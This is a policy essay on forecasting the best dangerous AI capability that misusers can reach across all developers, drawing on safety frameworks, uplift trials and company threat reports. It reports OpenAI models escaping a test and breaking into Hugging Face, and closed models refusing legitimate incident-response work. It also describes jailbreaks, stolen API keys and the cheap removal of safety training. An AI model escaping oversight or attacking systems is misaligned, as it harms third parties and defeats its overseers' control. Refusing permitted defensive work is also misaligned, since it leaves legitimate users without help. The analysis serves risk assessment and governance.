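# Forecasting the best capability available to misusers across all AI models

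## Dangerous capability thresholds and whose models forecasts follow

A dangerous capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which an AI model could seriously increase the risk of severe harm. The companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI and Google, set these thresholds in their safety policies, chiefly for help with cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and the automation of AI research. Forecasters try to estimate the crossing date, when a stated model or set of models first reaches a threshold, so that companies and governments can prepare. Many of these forecasts extrapolate from the past results of a single company's models. Someone who wants to misuse AI can choose among many companies' models and use more than one, so the date that matters for misuse may differ from the forecast date.

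### Thresholds and uplift

Thresholds matter to the companies because crossing one obliges them to act. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, built its 2023 policy on "if-then" commitments, under which a model that exceeds a certain level of capability should get stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. Other developers followed. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that tests AI models, twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, and nine of them used capability thresholds.

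OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for each kind of danger, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by carrying out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, or by finding and exploiting useful software weaknesses, without a person doing the work. It reaches Critical if, equipped with tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or can devise and execute new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model and during the development of a Critical one. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, the company announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to meet the Critical cyber threshold. The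 definitions may soon change, as Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the framework.

For biology, a model reaches OpenAI's High level if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, meaning people with basic technical training in a relevant field, so that they can make a biological or chemical weapon of a kind that already exists. This assistance is measured against what the same novices could do with the tools available in 2021. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons at a model that gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough uplift to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

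Uplift is how much access to a model increases what a person can achieve. Researchers can measure it with a trial in which one group uses the model and another does not. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a comparison in which non-experts wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of producing feasible instructions, compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This is a smaller increase than 4.7 times the success rate. If, hypothetically, 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that a little over half of the AI group did.

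The companies define their thresholds differently. OpenAI defines its cyber levels by what a model can do, while Google defines its level by the extra harm that would result. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that the same model could therefore satisfy OpenAI's High level without yet triggering Google's. They also note that Anthropic dropped cyberattacks as a category from version 3.0 of its policy, in February 2026, although it still tests for the ability. A forecast of when a threshold will be crossed therefore first needs to specify whose definition it uses.

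### Test scores as a stand-in

Testing these thresholds directly would mean carrying out an attack, so developers rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a computer can mark. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its policy covers and chooses an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score suggesting that the model may have reached the real threshold. A committee of company leaders then weighs the scores with other evidence, which can include laboratory studies and human experts' attempts to get dangerous help from the model. Google sets "alert thresholds" to give warning before a model reaches the critical level.

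In capture-the-flag exercises, a common cyber benchmark, a model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve hidden text. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on one such exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. These scores are not the probability that a real attack would succeed.

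One reason is that real attacks are chains. Anterola and colleagues model the chance of a successful attack as the product of the chances at each step, given that the earlier steps worked. A model with an 80% chance at each of six steps gets through all six only about 26% of the time. The expected harm then depends on two further quantities:

expected harm = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

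A benchmark mainly helps estimate the middle term. The other two depend on who is attacking, how often, and what they attack. Anterola and colleagues carry out the full calculation for cyberattacks, but they present their parameter values as illustrative assumptions. For biology, they conclude that the evidence is too limited to support a numerical estimate.

Biology also shows that a model can score well on an evaluation and still fall far short of enabling a novice to make a weapon. The uplift in the British study was in writing. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer by Carter Musheno published by the think tank CSIS, compares that study with a trial in which 153 participants did the laboratory work themselves. Access to AI models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether they completed the several stages. The two results are compatible, because a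 novice needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as written instructions. A null result from 153 people also doesn't rule out a modest effect, and the models in the trial are now more than a year old. In cyberspace, a good score is closer to a working attack, because the whole operation takes place on computers that the model can work with directly.

General measures are even less directly related to any particular threshold. One example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI estimates for each model from many benchmarks.

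### What lies behind a score

A test score reflects both a model and its harness, meaning the software, tools and limits around the model during the test. A harness may let the model run programs, search the web, keep notes or split a job into parts, and it may also cap the time or money the model can spend. The British institute, which calls the harness a "scaffold", used a standard set of software engineering tasks to compare models in a minimal harness with the best agents that outside developers had built around such models. In late 2024 the better harness raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Historically, the newest model in a minimal harness did not match the previous generation's best agent, though the gap had narrowed in the most recent tests. A misuser with an older model and a good harness may therefore have more capability than the model's release date suggests.

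OpenAI tries to allow for this by testing with its best harness and the highest settings, on a version of the model that rarely refuses. It still treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model might do in the world.

Repeated attempts also matter, because some misusers need only one success. The British institute normally runs each task ten times per model, which gives a stable success rate per attempt. A model that succeeds on 20% of attempts has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten, if the attempts are independent. Using this figure also assumes that failures have little consequence and that the user can recognise a success. Both assumptions are reasonable for someone who searches a copy of a program for flaws on their own machine. They are much weaker for an intrusion into a monitored network, where the first failure may alert the defenders.

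Another way to express ability is the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a human expert would need. The British institute found that the time horizon for unaided cyber tasks grew from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025, doubling about every eight months or faster. CSIS cites a May 2026 report by the same institute in which the horizon doubles every few months. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour fails half of all hour-long tasks, and its horizon is shorter at a stricter success rate. The measure suits forecasting because it has no ceiling at 100%, provided that testers can keep supplying longer tasks.

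### Who can use a model

A closed model runs only on the computers of its developer or of hosts the developer licenses. The company running it can refuse or monitor users' requests and close their accounts. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training produces. Google warns in its framework that releasing the weights may allow people to remove any safeguards the developer built in.

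Restricted release falls between general access and no access: the developer offers a closed model, or some of its functions, only to users it has vetted. For example, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT customers and developers within days, but kept the strongest cybersecurity functions for a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI says in *Safety overview* (2026) that it strengthened the protections against harmful cyber actions in the version it released broadly. Subscribers and trusted testers therefore have different capabilities available to them, even though both use Astra.

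Anterola and colleagues include this in their estimate of harm by using a multiplier for the type of release. General access through the developer's service counts as 1, vetted access as less than 1, and open weights can count as more, since users can copy and retrain the model and remove its protections. They concede that the evidence for the size of these multipliers is the weakest part of their model.

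### Four readings of one question

The question "When will AI cross this threshold?" is incomplete because it doesn't specify which models it covers. In a hypothetical example, two companies, Alder and Birch, have models that take a cyber test. Half the test is finding flaws in software, and the other half is writing code that exploits them. The threshold is an average score of 70.

| Month | Model | Who can use it | Finding | Exploiting | Average |
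|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Alder's first model | Anyone with an account | 64 | 46 | 55 |
| March | Birch's large model | Vetted testers; the public from September | 76 | 74 | 75 |
| June | Birch's small model | Anyone, as a download | 48 | 78 | 63 |
| December | Alder's second model | Anyone with an account | 74 | 72 | 73 |

An analyst who follows Alder predicts that its next model will cross the dangerous capability threshold in December, but the best model from any developer crosses it in March.

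The best model available to a person depends on who they are. A vetted tester gets Birch's large model in March, but a member of the public has to wait until September, when Birch opens it to everyone. Someone barred by both companies can use only the downloadable model, which scores 63, and so has no model above the threshold that year.

The fourth reading allows several models together. From June a member of the public can find flaws with Alder's first model, at 64, and exploit them with Birch's download, at 78. The average is 71, and neither model reaches the threshold alone. (The example assumes that the work passes from one model to the other without loss, which is generous.)

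Some of the crossing dates must fall in a certain order. The best model in the world crosses the threshold no later than the best model a particular person can use, and a person who can combine models crosses it no later than the same person using one model. A single company's models may cross before or after a member of the public can. The analyst who followed Alder was three months too late, or six if people combine models. One who had followed Birch's unreleased work would have said March, which was too early whether or not people combine models.

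OpenAI's forecast from the end of 2025 was about its own models. After the rise from 27% to 76%, the company expected its coming models to "continue on this trajectory" and planned as though each new one could reach High. That is a sensible way for a developer to decide when its own safeguards must be ready, but it doesn't show when anyone else's models will reach that level.

The companies' policies mention other developers only in relation to safeguards. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. Its conditions for doing so include acknowledging the change publicly and keeping its safeguards stricter than the competitor's. Google considers what other public models can already do when it judges how much risk its own release would add. Neither rule produces a date by which the field as a whole will cross a threshold,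 and the developers may lack the information to give one. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI complains that it increasingly makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories work to comparable standards.

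## The argument that a misuser faces the best model within reach

The case for forecasting across all developers rests on four premises:

1. The harm a misuser can do depends on what the misuser's tools can do, whoever made them.
2. The misuser can choose among models.
3. The misuser can find out which model is best for the job.
4. One developer's safeguards do not close off other developers' models.

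If all four hold, the quantity to forecast is a maximum. Take every model that a given person can actually use at a given time (the accessible set), score each one on the dangerous task, and keep the highest score:

best-available capability = the highest capability of any single model in the accessible set

Someone who can use models that score 55, 63 and 71 has a best-available capability of 71, and access to a fourth model that scores 60 doesn't change that. The crossing date for that person is the day they can first use a model that scores above the threshold, whichever company released it. But each premise of the argument is only partly true, so the highest score works better as an upper limit on what one model can give a misuser than as a description of what misusers usually do.

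### Harm and the number of users

Working attack code does the same damage whether Claude, GPT or a freely downloadable model wrote it. A model's maker influences who can use it and for what, but the accessible set already accounts for those differences in access.

A sceptic could accept this argument and still doubt that the best available capability matters, because harm also depends on how many people use each model. Suppose 1,000 criminals each make ten attempts with a popular model that succeeds 2% of the time, while 20 others each make ten attempts with a better model that succeeds 20% of the time. The first group succeeds about 200 times and the second about 40 times. For fraud and routine break-ins, a forecaster might therefore learn more from the average model in use than from the best one.

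The result is different for harms that weak models can't bring about. If the popular model never succeeds at a harder task and the better one succeeds 1% of the time, the 10,000 attempts with the popular model produce no successes. The 200 attempts with the better one have about an 87% chance of producing at least one, if the attempts are independent. Dangerous capability thresholds mostly concern harms of this kind. The best available model determines when such a harm becomes possible, and the number of people using it affects how soon it is likely to happen.

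Other barriers to misuse may keep harm low even after a model crosses a threshold. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a commentary in favour of open models, lists several: financial firms can block transactions, security companies can repair software flaws, and suppliers can control the ingredients of weapons. These barriers work or fail in much the same way whichever company's model the misuser has, so they give no reason to track one company's models rather than everyone's.

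### Choosing a model

It is less certain that misusers compare models before choosing one. People tend to stay with software they know, and a criminal whose current tool works well enough gains little by changing it. There is little public evidence on this, but one case fits that tendency. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* reports that an attacker used a compromised server to attack others, and that the server's owner recovered the attacker's working directory. The attacker used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for most of the attacks and made limited use of OpenAI's Codex. That may have been a considered choice or a habit, and a single case can't show how common the pattern is.

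Groups that have invested in one model have a further reason to stay with it. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, mentions a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex harness around Claude Code in autumn 2025. Adapting such a harness to a different model may take a lot of work. But the paper notes that once people know the recipe for a harness, it spreads freely, so later users can avoid much of the work.

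Habit is a weaker constraint on the misusers who matter most for severe harm. They are attempting something that a familiar but weaker tool can't do, so they have a reason to look elsewhere. A company or government that relies on misusers keeping to second-best tools is also vulnerable to any who switch. This argument supports planning for the most capable model available, but it gives little reason to expect misusers to adopt a new model on the day it appears.

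Choosing well also requires knowing which model is best. Rankings of general ability are easy to find but are an unreliable guide to a particular dangerous task. Even developers can be unsure what their own models do best. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters in July 2026 that models are now capable in so many ways that it is possible to lose track "of any one dimension that they're actually very capable at" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

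However, a misuser needs only one model that can do the task, not a full ranking. Suppose one of five accessible models can do it reliably. Someone who picks at random has a 20% chance of choosing that model, while someone who tries all five and can recognise a good result will find it. Recognising a good result is easier in some fields than in others. An attacker can run a piece of exploit code and see whether it works. A novice who asks five models for a laboratory protocol gets five plausible answers and may be unable to tell which is right. The premise that misusers can find the best model is therefore safer for cyberattacks than for biology, where a novice may get much less than the best available capability would suggest.

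### Refusals and the Hugging Face breach

Safeguards on a closed model hinder misusers even when another model is available. Refused requests waste their time, and repeated requests may lead the company to suspend the account. A nervous or unskilled misuser may give up the project as a result.

These burdens fall only on people who keep using the developer's model, and a defender's experience in July 2026 illustrates how quickly a determined user can leave. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. Its staff needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the agent had done. They first used leading models through commercial services, submitting large volumes of real attack commands. The providers' safeguards blocked these requests because,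 the company wrote, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Hugging Face then ran the analysis on its own computers with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the attacker's data and the stolen credentials stayed on Hugging Face's systems.

Forlini later reported that the models that refused were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they refused "a large part of that work". According to Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did*, Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, said that the closed models had also been slower and more expensive, and that the company "quickly switched". The intruder turned out to be a group of OpenAI's own models that had escaped from a test, so the breach involved no human misuser.

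Anthropic's safeguards plainly did not block access to Z.ai's model, but the episode is weaker evidence about misusers. Hugging Face had skilled staff, computers that could run a large model, and no reason to hide. It needed a model to read logs, and a model good enough for that may be much worse at breaking into systems. An attacker who turned to GLM-5.2 after a refusal might have had to accept a worse tool, and the episode doesn't show how much worse.

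A developer's safeguards can reduce a misuser's capability only by the gap between the developer's model and the best alternative within the misuser's reach. Suppose the best closed model scores 85 on a dangerous task and the best downloadable model scores 70. If the safeguards on all closed models work perfectly, a misuser has 70 instead of 85. If a rival's closed model scores 80 and has poor safeguards, the safeguards on the best model lower the misuser's score by only five points. If the downloadable model catches up with the best closed model, safeguards no longer reduce the misuser's capability. Goemans and colleagues similarly argue that governing AI through its models depends to a large extent on closed models keeping their lead over open-weight ones. They warn that extra computing at the time of use can shrink that lead, and that malicious actors may then turn to open-weight models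 rather than try to get around a closed model's safeguards.

Safeguards on closed models also fail in practice. In recent breaches, attackers tricked models into treating the work as legitimate defence, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. A successful jailbreak like this puts the refusing model back in the misuser's accessible set. Governments can also remove models from that set. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports of a jailbreak in Fable's cyber safeguards, according to Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. The best capability available to a particular person can therefore fall as well as rise, at least while it depends on closed models.

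### Marginal risk

If misusers already have good models, a new release matters only for what it adds. This is the idea of marginal risk. For the capability of a single model, it follows directly from the maximum:

added capability = the new model's score minus the previous best-available score, or zero if the new model scores lower

Whether a new model raises the best capability available to a misuser depends on which models that person can already use. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-OSS, its first open-weight language model in several years. According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI approved the release partly because the model was behind the closed frontier, including GPT-5, which it released two days later. That comparison is fair for someone whose requests GPT-5 will answer, but someone it refuses has to rely on other models, many of them downloadable, and a model well behind the frontier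 may still be the best of those.

Supporters of open models use marginal risk to argue that open releases do little harm. In the same commentary, AI Frontiers said that even the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages", so there was little evidence that open models raised catastrophic risk materially above the baseline. That judgement was about August 2025, and OpenAI has since put GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity. The premise about the best models is therefore out of date, at least in that field, and the conclusion about open models now depends on how far they lag behind the best ones.

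A more basic weakness is that small additions accumulate. If ten releases in a row each add two points to the best available score, it goes from 55 to 75 and passes a threshold of 70, even though each company could truthfully say that its own model added almost nothing.

A release can also increase risk without raising the maximum. A model that only matches the best one, but costs a tenth as much or runs on an ordinary computer, gives more people the same capability and so increases the number of attempts at misuse. Open weights may also be impossible to withdraw if a dangerous ability comes to light after release, as AI Frontiers concedes. An open-weight model that matches a closed one already on the market does not raise the maximum when it is released, but it keeps the capability available if the closed model's developer later tightens its safeguards or a government blocks the closed model.

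The companies' thresholds, by contrast, use fixed baselines that don't change when a rival releases a new model. OpenAI's biology level, for example, uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. A model can therefore cross a threshold even when its marginal risk over rivals' models is close to zero.

After the Hugging Face breach, David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI and crypto czar, argued that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that "Chinese models handle without issue", as Forlini reported. The argument holds where the Chinese model is as good at the task and as easy to use. Where the American model is better, lifting its limits increases what misusers can do. GLM-5.2's ability to analyse Hugging Face's logs doesn't establish which is the case for attacks. Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.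 Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment firm Robert W. Baird, told CNA that companies should move from one set of refusals for everybody towards "controlled capability allocation", which would give verified defenders more than the general public. OpenAI did something like this when it brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme after the breach.

### A weaker model with one strong skill

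Comparing overall scores can also miss a model that is worse on average but best at one part of a job. In the earlier example, Birch's small model averages 12 points less than its large one but scores higher at exploiting flaws, 78 to 74. A vetted tester who finds flaws with the large model and exploits them with the small one averages 77, compared with 75 using the large model alone.

The gain can be much larger when one step limits the whole task. Suppose an attack has two steps, and the best model has a 90% chance of completing the first and a 5% chance of completing the second. The attack then works 4.5% of the time. A new model that cannot do the first step but has a 50% chance of completing the second raises this to 45%, if the user can pass work between the two models. An analyst who compared only the models' overall scores might conclude that the new model added nothing.

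Real models are uneven in this way. Goemans and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat Google's Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks although Gemini 3 was generally the better model. DeepSeek's model used between 1.5 and 2.5 times as many tokens, the fragments of text that models process, so it did more work on each problem. The paper also describes a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, which performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini after researchers applied a new method of using extra computing power. These comparisons don't measure skill at attacks or weapons, but they show that a model's general rank is a poor guide to whether it will be the best at a particular task.

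### Rivals' models in company policies

OpenAI's framework takes marginal risk into account in a clause on less careful competitors. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, even if the rival hasn't released it, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" that it requires in that area. It must acknowledge the change, stay stricter than the rival, and judge that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". A separate passage requires OpenAI's safety advisers to consider the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever they decide whether safeguards are sufficient, and doesn't repeat these conditions.

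*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that several of the twelve companies it reviewed, not just OpenAI, measure risk relative to competitors.

The case for such clauses is that one developer's restraint may change little. If a rival's model is as capable, as easy to obtain and less guarded, strict safeguards don't reduce the best capability available to a misuser, but they still hinder legitimate users. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, complained to Forlini that defenders handling an incident can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code or get their accounts flagged. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London told CNA that restricting defenders while attackers still have capable models creates an "asymmetric disadvantage". Restraint can also put the developer at a competitive disadvantage, as it did when OpenAI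 suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

Every company can make this argument about the others. If Alder points to Birch's weak safeguards as a reason to loosen its own, and Birch then points to Alder's, both may end up with less protection than either would have chosen alone. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could collectively weaken standards over time. They also scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. This makes the problem worse, because a company without a fixed limit has little except its rivals to measure itself against. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause was already a focus of criticism when OpenAI published it.

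OpenAI's promise to stay stricter than the rival would halt this spiral if every company made and kept it. Suppose Alder's safeguards rate 10 and Birch's rate 6. Alder could go down to 7, but Birch could not then cite Alder as a reason to loosen its own safeguards, because Alder's would still be stricter. Safeguards would settle just above the level of the least careful company. That level could be very low, because users can remove the safeguards on an open-weight model, so almost any safeguard on a closed model is stricter.

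The condition about overall risk is a stronger protection. If OpenAI's model scores 85 on a dangerous task and an unguarded rival scores 70, removing OpenAI's safeguards raises the best score available to misusers from 70 to 85, which increases the risk. Applied strictly, the condition would let OpenAI relax its safeguards only on tasks that the rival's model already does at least as well, and checking this would mean comparing the models subtask by subtask. The condition should also rule out relaxing safeguards in response to a model that a rival has developed but not released, because misusers can't use such a model unless someone steals or leaks it.

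Each of these judgements requires reliable information about other companies' models. OpenAI has proposed common standards that would require companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass a set level of capability. It believes this would remove the competitive disadvantage that more cautious companies face. InfoCom reports that OpenAI wants to base the levels on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, and on other evaluations. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A regulator relying on perplexity alone could therefore underrate a model that performs unusually well because it reasons for longer.

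## Which models novices, criminal groups and states can reach

The set of models an actor can access depends on who the actor is and on the date. A student with a free chatbot account, a gang that buys stolen logins and an intelligence agency with its own data centres can each use different models. Forecasting the best capability available to misusers therefore requires a separate set for each kind of actor, and a rule for deciding which models belong in it.

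### Nominal and effective access

An actor has nominal access to a model if they can send it requests through an account, a working API key or a copy of the weights. They have effective access if the model will also do the dangerous task for them, well enough and for long enough to complete it. The accessible set includes only models to which the actor has effective access.

Suppose someone has accounts for two closed models and knows of a downloadable one. The closed models score 85 and 60 on a dangerous task, and the downloadable model scores 70. The model that scores 85 refuses the task, and the one that scores 60 does it. The best capability available to this person is 60 if they can't run the downloadable model. Learning to run it on a rented computer raises that to 70, without anyone releasing a new model.

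Anthropic's September 2026 report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a case of this gap. A researcher in a region that Anthropic doesn't serve spent weeks and thousands of messages planning experiments to adapt a bird flu virus to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers, which screen requests for dangerous biology, kept all of this work on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, models from its weakest class. The company judged that the help was mainly clerical and much less than its better models would have given. It doesn't claim that the researcher meant harm. Anthropic was assessing its own safeguards, but its judgement is plausible because those two older models have limited ability.

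What someone can get a model to do depends on the request as well as the person. In another of Anthropic's cases, someone using a reseller had Opus 5, a much stronger model, draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The application was on how orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes smallpox, disable the immune system. The classifiers did not block the work because it aimed to weaken the virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

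Buyers in the grey market may not get the model they pay for. Anthropic found a group that sold cheap "Claude" access, sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole their logins. Anthropic also accuses the Chinese developer Moonshot of forwarding almost 300,000 requests from users of its Kimi model to Claude over ten days without telling them. A survey that asked misusers which model they used would have recorded the wrong model for both groups of users.

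Misusers can also lose access to a model. If a company has a 10% chance each day of detecting and closing a misused account, the user has about a 4% chance of keeping it for 30 days. Detection can put the model out of reach for someone with a single account, but someone who can easily open another loses only a little time. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave life scientists in unsupported regions covert access to Claude, and the operator was back within days.

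### What each company can see

Most public evidence about misusers' choices comes from AI companies' threat reports, and each company mainly sees its own service. OpenAI acknowledged this in the June 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, where it welcomed reports by Google and Anthropic for giving a fuller view of misuse. Companies also select which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its own as the most notable and novel it found, not as typical misuse, and no company can report misuse it failed to detect.

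A company usually learns that a misuser also uses other models only when the user reveals it. According to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), a group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to refine phishing software that they wanted to run on the Chinese model DeepSeek, and a Russian operator used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed to be for another company's video model. OpenAI also confirmed that Anthropic had flagged an actor whose accounts OpenAI had already shut down. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* described the use of several models as increasingly common, and the February 2026 edition said that threat actors may use different models at different points in their work. Neither statement includes a count, so the increase could partly reflect better investigation.

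Companies with different sources of information also reach different conclusions. In October 2025 Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told Axios that the company mostly saw threat actors using ChatGPT to improve existing tactics. A month later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described attackers moving beyond using AI for productivity, to malware that uses AI to change its behaviour while it runs. Google monitors its own Gemini models and also investigates break-ins for victims through its subsidiary Mandiant, so it can find attacks that relied on other companies' models or on none. In May 2026 Google announced the first case in which it believed an attacker had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, an attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Investigators may be able to tell from evidence on a victim's computers that AI helped,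 but not which model.

Companies could estimate how many misusers they miss by comparing lists of those they have identified. Suppose one company has identified 100 misusers and another 80, with 20 on both lists. If being on one list didn't affect the chance of being on the other, the total would be about 100 × 80 / 20 = 400, and the companies would have identified 160 of them. The real total would probably be higher, because people who use several services are more likely to appear on both lists. Someone who only runs a downloaded model on their own computer would appear on neither. Threat reports therefore understate the use of open-weight models, and they can't show that misusers prefer closed ones.

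### Novices

Novices mainly get access to AI models through free chatbots, paid subscriptions, and websites that run open-weight models for their visitors. Subscriptions are cheap enough that money rarely limits access. Most novices can't set up a large open-weight model themselves, and the small ones that fit on a laptop are much less capable. Safeguards restrict novices more than anyone else, partly because novices have fewer ways around a refusal and partly because companies design some safeguards specifically to stop them. Anthropic, for example, built its biological classifier to keep novices away from information that would help them make known weapons.

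Lack of skill limits novices most, though AI is making it matter less in cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) described a criminal with only basic coding skills who was selling AI-generated ransomware. Anthropic later studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk actors now differ from low-risk ones in how well they organise the AI's work, not in technical skill. The sample includes only people Anthropic caught, and technical skill may still help others avoid detection. But publicly available software for running attack agents already does some of the organising, so a novice with good software of this kind and a model that doesn't refuse may need little else.

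Controlled trials are the best way to measure what novices can do with the models they can reach. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing people working with AI, people working with only ordinary tools such as web search, and AI working alone. It measures harmful uplift as the success rate of people with AI divided by the success rate of people without it, so a rise from 5% to 15% gives a ratio of 3. If nobody succeeds without AI but some people do with it, the ratio is infinite, which the paper treats as a warning that AI has given people a new capability. It recommends trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest increase that would matter for safety, for example a fivefold increase. The existing studies it reviewed had too few participants, lacked control groups or used inconsistent methods.

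Even a trial that met these standards would measure the value of choosing among models only if it compared a group using a single company's model with a group free to use any model a novice can reach. If 15% of the first group and 20% of the second succeeded, against 5% of people without AI, their success rates would be three and four times the rate without AI. A forecast based on one company's model would miss that difference. The second group could also do worse than the first if its members couldn't tell which model's answer to trust.

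The lack of such a trial also limits what we can conclude about today's novices from the null result in the 153-person laboratory trial. Trials take months, and the set of accessible models can change several times before the results appear. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using earlier trials to learn how uplift changes with benchmark scores, and estimating a new model's uplift from its scores alone. They would run new human trials only as spot checks or when the estimate passes a set level. The method would need many more sound trials than they found.

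### Criminal groups

Criminal groups can use everything a novice can, and they can also steal or buy access. An API key is a code that lets software use a company's models at the key owner's expense. Anthropic points out that a stolen key gives a thief something to sell, computing power that someone else pays for, and cover, because the activity appears to come from the owner. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for data theft and extortion, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In spring 2026 a lone French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. His system also checked findings from different AI models.

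Money therefore does little to limit criminals' access. They can also run an open-weight model on rented computers, which removes the risk that a developer will detect them and close their accounts. The model's built-in safeguards are a small obstacle. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a large version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing. Doing the same to today's bigger models may cost more, though probably not enough to deter an organised group. The main drawback is lower quality, for as long as open-weight models trail closed ones.

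Model quality may not matter much for ordinary fraud. Anthropic found a China-based studio that used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The studio also used a smaller model from another company to suggest replies that its hired staff could send, and an image model to make pictures. It seems to have chosen the weaker models because they were good enough.

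Detection is the main limit on criminals' use of ordinary closed models, and it slows them down more than it reduces their capability. For the strongest models, the limit is vetting. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model. According to Anthropic, every attempt to get access failed.

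Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, all the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. None involved Mythos, its restricted cyber model, or Fable, the strongest model it offers the public. Fable's stronger safeguards may explain part of this. But Fable was available for only the last few months of the period the report covers, criminals may have been satisfied with cheaper models, and Anthropic may have missed some cases.

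### States

States can use domestic models on their own computers and pay for as much commercial access as they want. They employ specialists who can build harnesses and adapt open-weight models to a particular task. They are also the most likely to be able to steal a closed model's weights.

Yet some of the best-documented state operations used American commercial models. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed the best known, by GTG-1002, the suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that built a harness around Claude Code. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that this way of working had spread to every class of actor it investigated. In one case, a Russian-speaking espionage operation that Anthropic links to the group Midnight Blizzard targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and used AI at stages from building its tools to removing the stolen data. Microsoft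 had published a report on one of the operation's methods in July 2026, so Anthropic's records aren't the only evidence for the case. Another operation, by Chinese speakers, targeted about 50 organisations and found more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month. Two of its operators were undergraduates, which makes it harder to say how far a state was involved.

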